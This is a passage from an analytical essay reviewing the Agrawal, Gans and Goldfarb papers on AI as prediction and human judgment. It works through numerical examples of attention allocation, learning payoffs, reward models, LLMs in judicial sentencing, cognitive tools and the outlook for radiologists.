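Up to this point the person has given each decision full attention, but in the last part of the paper Agrawal and colleagues ask what happens when one person is responsible for many decisions. They borrow a distinction from organisational economics, made by Aghion and Tirole (1997) in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over the decision. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a manager and a subordinate both try to find out what the available projects are worth. The manager picks the project she likes best if she succeeds, and otherwise approves whatever the subordinate proposes, because choosing blindly would probably be worse. An overloaded manager therefore approves many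 projects that are not the best for her, but her subordinates work harder to find projects because they are more likely to get their way.

Agrawal and colleagues put a machine in the subordinate's place. It has no interests and needs no motivation, and its predictions are equally good however many decisions it covers. The only scarce resource is the person's attention. The person is responsible for a range of settings that differ in Δ, the size of the hidden opportunities and costs. They can notice hidden features only in the settings they watch, and λb falls as they watch more of them. In the other settings they follow the prediction, so the machine has real authority there.

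Suppose there are two equally common settings, with Δ = 5 and Δ = 9, and a perfect prediction for every decision (e = 1). The other numbers are as before. Never missing a hidden cost is worth 0.10 where Δ = 5 and 0.50 where Δ = 9. λb is 0.9 if the person watches one setting and 0.5 if they watch both.

- Watching both settings gains 0.5 × (0.10 + 0.50) = 0.30.
- Watching only the setting with Δ = 9 gains 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.45.

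The person therefore leaves the setting with Δ = 5 to the machine. Dividing their attention would gain them 0.05 there but lose them 0.20 in the other setting. They would watch both only if λb stayed above 0.75. Proposition 3 extends this to a continuous range of settings, with a cut-off Δ* below which the machine has real authority and above which the person judges.

In the model, letting through some costs that the person could have caught is the best use of limited attention, though to an outsider it could look like negligence. But this requires the person to know in advance how large the hidden features in each setting can be, even though nobody can describe the features themselves. An experienced doctor may well know which kinds of case tend to bring bad surprises. This knowledge is harder to get in unfamiliar situations, where the authors consider judgment most necessary.

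Better prediction can widen the machine's domain. According to Proposition 4, the cut-off rises with e if, for the borderline setting,

λb(S + Δ − R) ≤ λg(R + Δ + r − 2S).

So more frequent predictions help at least as much in that setting when nobody is watching it as when somebody is. Where Δ = 5, the condition holds unless the person is more than three times as good at noticing costs as at noticing opportunities. Suppose λg is 0.5 however many settings the person watches. If predictions never arrived, watching both settings would gain 0.50, and watching only the one with Δ = 9 would gain 0.35. As e rises, the advantage of watching both shrinks, and once e is above 0.5, the person leaves the setting with Δ = 5 to the machine.

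The condition is stricter than necessary. Agrawal and colleagues assume that divided attention lowers only λb, which matters only when there is a prediction. Watching another setting therefore cannot do harm in decisions without a prediction. If doing so is not worthwhile overall, the loss must come from decisions with a prediction, and that loss grows as predictions become more frequent. So under the paper's assumptions, better prediction never leads a person to watch more settings.

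This would change if divided attention mainly made people worse at noticing opportunities. Suppose λb stayed at 0.9 while λg fell from 0.9 to 0.5 when the person watched both settings. The person would then watch only the setting with Δ = 9 while predictions were rare, and both settings once e was above about 0.59. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb give no evidence about which skill suffers more from distraction.

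Greater complexity can also widen the machine's domain (Proposition 5). In the first paper complexity meant a larger number of states, but here it means that settings with a large Δ become more common. Suppose predictions are again perfect and watching both settings lowers λb only to 0.8. If the settings are equally common, watching both gains 0.48 and watching one gains 0.45. If the setting with Δ = 9 accounts for three quarters of the decisions, watching both gains 0.64 and watching only that setting gains 0.675. The person then leaves the other setting to the machine, because the added mistakes in the setting with Δ = 9 would outweigh the benefit of watching the other one.

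Agrawal and colleagues present this as another reason to doubt that people have the advantage in complex work, but they note that the total amount of human judgment could rise or fall. In the example, the person goes from watching every decision to three quarters of them. If the person had watched only the setting with Δ = 9 from the start, the same change would have raised the share they watched from half to three quarters.

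## Whether machines can supply the judgment

In the results so far, people supply the judgment. The first reader to comment on the essay by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb doubted that this would last. The reader asked why a program that can predict what most people would say about an ethical question can't just adopt their answer. The essay's self-driving car already works this way, since its software predicts what a human driver would do. The reader granted that hard ethical cases might be difficult to predict until there was more data on them. But any subject can be hard to predict without enough data, so this difficulty does not separate judgment from prediction.

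Another reader defended the human role by pointing to liability. A machine might advise against an expensive treatment because the patient has a 10 percent chance of survival. If the family later hears of someone who survived with the same odds, they will blame the company behind the machine. A doctor who talks the choice through with them can take on that liability at lower cost. This is a reason to keep a person involved even if the machine chooses equally well, but it does not show that the person judges better.

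### Judgments as training data

Agrawal and colleagues concede much of the first reader's point in the conclusion of *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*. When a person overrides a machine because of a hidden cost, the machine gains an example. With enough examples, it may infer when such costs arise and stop recommending the risky action in those cases. In the previous section's example, a person who never missed a hidden cost added 0.10 per prediction. If the machine learned to catch half of these costs itself, that person would add only 0.05.

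Agrawal and colleagues consider how a designer might speed this up by supplying predictions more often to collect examples of people noticing hidden costs, and withholding some to collect examples of people noticing hidden opportunities.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb also name some limits. Events such as presidential elections are too rare to provide enough examples, people may keep information private, and workers who expect the machine to replace them have a reason to sabotage its training. Sabotage is probably less of an obstacle now that a firm can buy a model trained on other people's work. Rarity is an obstacle for people too, since in the payoff-finding model nobody judges in the rarest states and a default applies. Rare events leave a role for human judgment only if people can handle them without having seen many examples, and neither model explains how they would.

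Agrawal and colleagues add that judgment in their model is accurate, whereas psychologists and behavioural economists have found human judgment to be biased. With the numbers from the previous section, noticing a real hidden cost gains 1, because the person gets 6 instead of 5, but imagining a cost that isn't there loses 4, because the person gets 6 instead of 10. One false alarm for every four real costs noticed would therefore cancel the gain from judgment.

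### When people respond to the algorithm

Prat disagreed with the blog's readers. In his comment on the first paper, he called judgment a different kind of problem, one that "cannot be solved through the analysis of big data". His university can predict an applicant's grades but not what those grades are worth to the university in the long run. He recommended finding that out through theory-guided studies of the past or qualitative research.

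Prat also pointed out that people change their behaviour in response to an algorithm. University applicants hire consultants to learn what admissions offices look for, and thieves adapt to fraud detection. The bank that loses $10 by refusing an honest customer therefore approves payments with a 5 percent chance of fraud. If thieves learn to imitate such payments and 15 percent of them become fraudulent, approving one loses the bank $13.30 on average, while refusing it loses $8.50. The bank should now refuse these payments, but a rule based on its old data would still approve them. No data exist on how people will behave under a rule that nobody has adopted, so Prat argued that the bank needs a model of how they will respond.

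He counted this as part of the judgment problem. But how thieves will react is a fact about the world, so in the first paper's terms anticipating it is a prediction, though a difficult one. Goldfarb discussed a similar case in *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*, a May 2026 interview on the podcast Justified Posteriors. One of the hosts imagined a machine that sees a crowd with umbrellas, infers rain and leaves the garden unwatered, when the crowd is actually a protest. Goldfarb called this a failure of prediction. In his view, judgment is deciding whether it is worth going outside to check, or running the sprinkler anyway.

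### Learning payoffs by experience

*Human Judgment and AI Pricing* assumes that people learn payoffs from experience instead of by thinking. In each period a machine reveals the state, and with probability λ the decision-maker learns what the risky action pays in that state. They remember this payoff, unlike in the payoff-finding model. Someone who does not know the state learns nothing, so people need predictions to acquire judgment.

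Once users have acquired judgment, they may stop needing predictions. Suppose again that R = 10, r = 0, S = 6 and v = 0.5, with two equally likely states. A quarter of users will discover that the risky action is best in both states, and another quarter that the safe action is. Both groups will do the same thing whatever the machine predicts. For the other half, the best action depends on the state. They get 8 on average with predictions and 6 without, so they would pay up to 2 per period. In general, a share 2v(1 − v) of users still benefits from predictions.

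The seller cannot charge the full 2 without losing customers earlier. Someone who has found that the safe action is best in one state has to keep paying while they wait to learn about the other. The highest price at which they will do so is

p = λ(R − S) / (2[λ + 4(1 − δ)]),

or about 1.43 if λ = 0.5 and δ = 0.95. Agrawal and colleagues prove that a sufficiently patient seller does best to charge this price.

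Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb also sketch a version in which the decision-maker tries the risky action to learn its payoff. The risky action yields 5 on average, 1 less than the safe one. They maintain that only a human can learn the payoffs for now, but this procedure doesn't require a human. A program can try an action, record the result and repeat the actions that work well, provided that someone has told it how to measure the result. Profit may be a good enough measure for a shop testing prices, but finding a measure is most of the problem for a patient weighing pain against risk.

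### Training on human preferences

Developers of language models approach this problem by asking people which results they prefer. In a common method, people compare two answers to the same request, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score, and the usual formula for the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

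If 73 percent of people prefer A, its score is higher by about 1. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores.

Scoring answers this way comes close to predicting payoffs. The request describes the state, the answer is the action, and the score is an estimate of what the action is worth. Agrawal and colleagues assumed in the first paper that finding payoffs was not a prediction problem, but this method treats it as one.

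However, the score estimates how much people like an answer when they read it, which may differ from how well it turns out for someone who follows it. The score also pools the preferences of many people. For example, a bank that loses $10 by offending an honest customer should approve a payment with a 5 percent chance of fraud, but a bank that loses $1 should refuse it. A model trained on the preferences of both banks cannot advise each one correctly unless the bank states this loss, which requires the bank to make the judgment itself.

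Kevin Bryan, a colleague of the three economists at Toronto's Rotman School of Management, told Justified Posteriors in June 2026 that he thinks AI can predict a person's payoffs in simple cases, such as how much they dislike getting wet. But developers do not retrain the major language models for each user. The models only store some information about the user, so he thinks the need for human judgment is still "pretty binding".

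Even imperfect training of this kind weakens the essay's forecast, because the people who compare answers judge once and the model applies what it has learned from them to any number of later requests. Every payoff may still come from a person, but the amount of human judgment no longer has to rise with the number of decisions.

### Judges and call centres

Criminal sentencing is a useful source of evidence because judges must weigh outcomes, and they weigh them differently. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), every language model came closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges did. The study suggests that properly prompted models can be more accurate than judges. This overstates the result, because anyone who avoids extremes will be close to an average. If three judges choose 2, 4 and 6 years, they are an average of 1.3 years from their mean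 of 4, and a machine that chooses 4.5 is half a year from it. But the result does support the blog's first reader, who had asked about a machine that predicts the human consensus.

In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, an experiment that 31 US federal judges had taken earlier. The experiment simulated an appeal in a war crimes case, and the researchers varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, while the opposite was true of the judges. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), Posner and Saran conclude that AI should support human judges and not try to replicate them. Yet if the judges' sympathy was a bias, GPT-4o decided better than they did. Whether it was a bias is a question of judgment that past decisions cannot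 settle.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment*, discuss a study of call centres by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues. AI raised the number of problems resolved per hour by 14 percent on average and by 34 percent for novices and low-skilled workers, but had little effect on the most skilled. Agrawal and his co-authors attribute this to skilled agents having been better at predicting the best response to a customer, which the AI could do equally well. They suggest that AI helps weaker workers by predicting what stronger ones would do. This is the substitution the blog's readers had described. Choosing the best response could easily have counted as judgment before a machine learned to do it.

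The article contrasts this with a study in which AI appeared to help scientists with better judgment the most. That study cannot be used as evidence because MIT said in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the data.

### Machines with some judgment

In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal and colleagues divide judgment in a new way, into opportunity judgment and payoff judgment. They model a person who improves a piece of work in rounds, such as a designer revising a product. In each round, the person sees a possible improvement with probability γ, their opportunity judgment. If they see none, the work ends. Otherwise they put in effort e, and the improvement succeeds with a probability that depends on effort and skill. A success is worth Δ only if the person knows how to use it, and the probability that they do, α, is their payoff judgment. In a medical version, α is the chance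 that a doctor can identify a treatment for the condition they have diagnosed.

A cognitive tool, such as design software or AI, makes success more likely or effort less burdensome, but it also makes extra effort less worthwhile. Suppose that α = 0.5, Δ = 3.2, each unit of effort reduces the payoff by 1, and the chance of success is √(e + θ), where e is effort and θ is the quality of the tool. Without a tool, the best effort is 0.64, the chance of success is 0.8, and each opportunity is worth 0.64 after subtracting effort. With θ = 0.3, the best effort falls to 0.34, the chance of success stays at 0.8, and each opportunity is worth 0.94.

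The tool therefore adds 0.30 per opportunity. A person with γ = 0.5 can expect one opportunity and gains 0.30, while a person with γ = 0.75 can expect three and gains 0.90. This is why opportunity judgment always complements the tool. Payoff judgment does not affect the gain per opportunity. If α were 0.6, the tool would still add 0.30, because it does not change how often improvements succeed.

According to Proposition 2, the tool and payoff judgment are complements only if the tool makes successes more frequent. The tool may make them rarer if people cut their effort sharply. Someone who succeeds 90 percent of the time alone might succeed only 80 percent with a tool, because further checking no longer seems worth the effort. Payoff judgment is then worth less to them because they have fewer successes to use. This does not happen in the medical version, because AI always makes the diagnosis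 more accurate.

The result on opportunities is compatible with the second paper's finding that prediction lowered the value of noticing hidden opportunities, because "opportunity" means something different in each. In the second paper, an opportunity was a reason to take a risky action that a prediction might have justified anyway. Here it is the start of a new piece of work, and the tool has no use without that work.

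Agrawal and colleagues cite little evidence that separates these skills. The closest is a 2024 experiment by Roldán-Monés, who gave an AI tool to randomly chosen participants in a university debating competition. The tool made weaker debaters clearer and improved stronger debaters' credibility, rhetoric and refutation. Agrawal and colleagues interpret clarity as skill and the other three as judgment, but the experiment did not measure judgment separately.

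Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb previously treated judgment as something machines lack entirely, but their model of automation gives a machine both kinds of judgment, fixed in advance at a fraction of the human level. If a person has γ = 0.75 and the machine's γ is 90 percent of that, the machine can expect 2.08 opportunities, compared with the person's 3. The machine must then gain 44 percent more from each opportunity to match the person.

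From this they derive the paradox that better tools may make full automation less attractive, because the tools raise what a person can achieve. This follows only if the automated system does not improve along with the tools. The model also rules out a machine that judges better than a person. Judgment fixed in advance is a better description of a written rule than of a language model, whose answer can depend on any detail of the case that the user supplies.

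*Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) models AI as an independent worker. Routine workers extrapolate from existing knowledge, while "geniuses", human or artificial, work out new answers at a cost that rises with the square of the distance from what is known. Artificial geniuses may be less efficient than human ones, but their number is unlimited. If the squared distance is multiplied by 2 for humans and 3 for AI, the human's cost is lower by 0.04 at a distance of 0.2 and by 0.25 at a distance of 0.5. The few human geniuses therefore move to the questions furthest from existing knowledge. Under the paper's assumptions, any AI efficient enough to be worth using on every question eventually displaces all routine workers. In the model, everyone knows from the start what a right answer is worth, so nobody has to work out payoffs. Human ethical judgment comes up only in the conclusion,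 as a topic for future research.

In interviews the authors still reserve a role for people. In UX Magazine's *What AI as Cheap Prediction Means for Enterprise Transcript*, recorded after the release of ChatGPT, Gans calls it "uniquely human" to weigh carrying an umbrella on a dry day against getting wet. He also describes All Day TA, a company he started with Bryan, whose software answers students' questions in place of the professor. By his account it gives nearly the same answers he would and is more polite and compassionate than he is, although the essay had expected people to provide the emotional support.

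Goldfarb told the Justified Posteriors podcast that machines can in principle learn to predict judgment if they have enough data. He credited Prat's comment with this idea, although the published comment takes nearly the opposite view. He still sees limits, because the data may be too scarce, tastes change and nobody observes what would have happened after a different choice. He also argued that machines that serve people ultimately depend on people for information about what people want. That is hard to dispute, but people can be the source of payoffs without doing the work of finding them, and only that work earns a wage.

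Some of the judgment may move to the choice of machine. Goldfarb described a manager at a large health-care organisation who used to build AI tools and now hears 20 or more sales pitches a week and accepts one or two. Goldfarb said that choosing a supplier means delegating to it one's understanding of what matters. The choice takes judgment, but it replaces many smaller judgments that staff would otherwise have made. Goldfarb acknowledged that a few developers could gain extraordinary power this way.

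### Radiology after ten years

Hinton made his remark about radiologists on 27 October 2016, three weeks before the essay appeared. Agrawal and colleagues note in the first paper that radiologists had worried about computers since 1960, and by 2016 IBM and the start-up Enlitic were applying machine learning to scans. They count reading the scan as prediction, and the radiologist often reports only that the scan does not exclude a disease such as pneumonia. Even if only people can judge, radiologists could lose their work to a machine that reads the scan and another specialist who decides whether to do a biopsy. Agrawal and colleagues mention a combined radiologist and pathologist as one possible new job.

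In May 2026 Goldfarb said there were still plenty of radiologists. He also said that self-driving vehicles had taken longer than the authors expected, while language and programming had become prediction problems faster than he anticipated.

The fact that radiologists still have jobs is weak evidence that machines cannot judge. Radiologists may be supplying judgment that machines lack, but hospitals may also have been slow to reorganise. Bryan thinks that the difficulty of fitting AI into organisations limits its usefulness more than the divide between prediction and judgment does, and that Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb would now agree.

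Goldfarb expects a smaller role for people in medicine than the essay described. If machines become good at diagnosis and at "identifying appropriate treatments", he foresees a new kind of medical professional, trained for perhaps two to four years, who mainly talks with patients. Yet in the 2025 model, identifying a treatment for a diagnosed condition is the doctor's payoff judgment.
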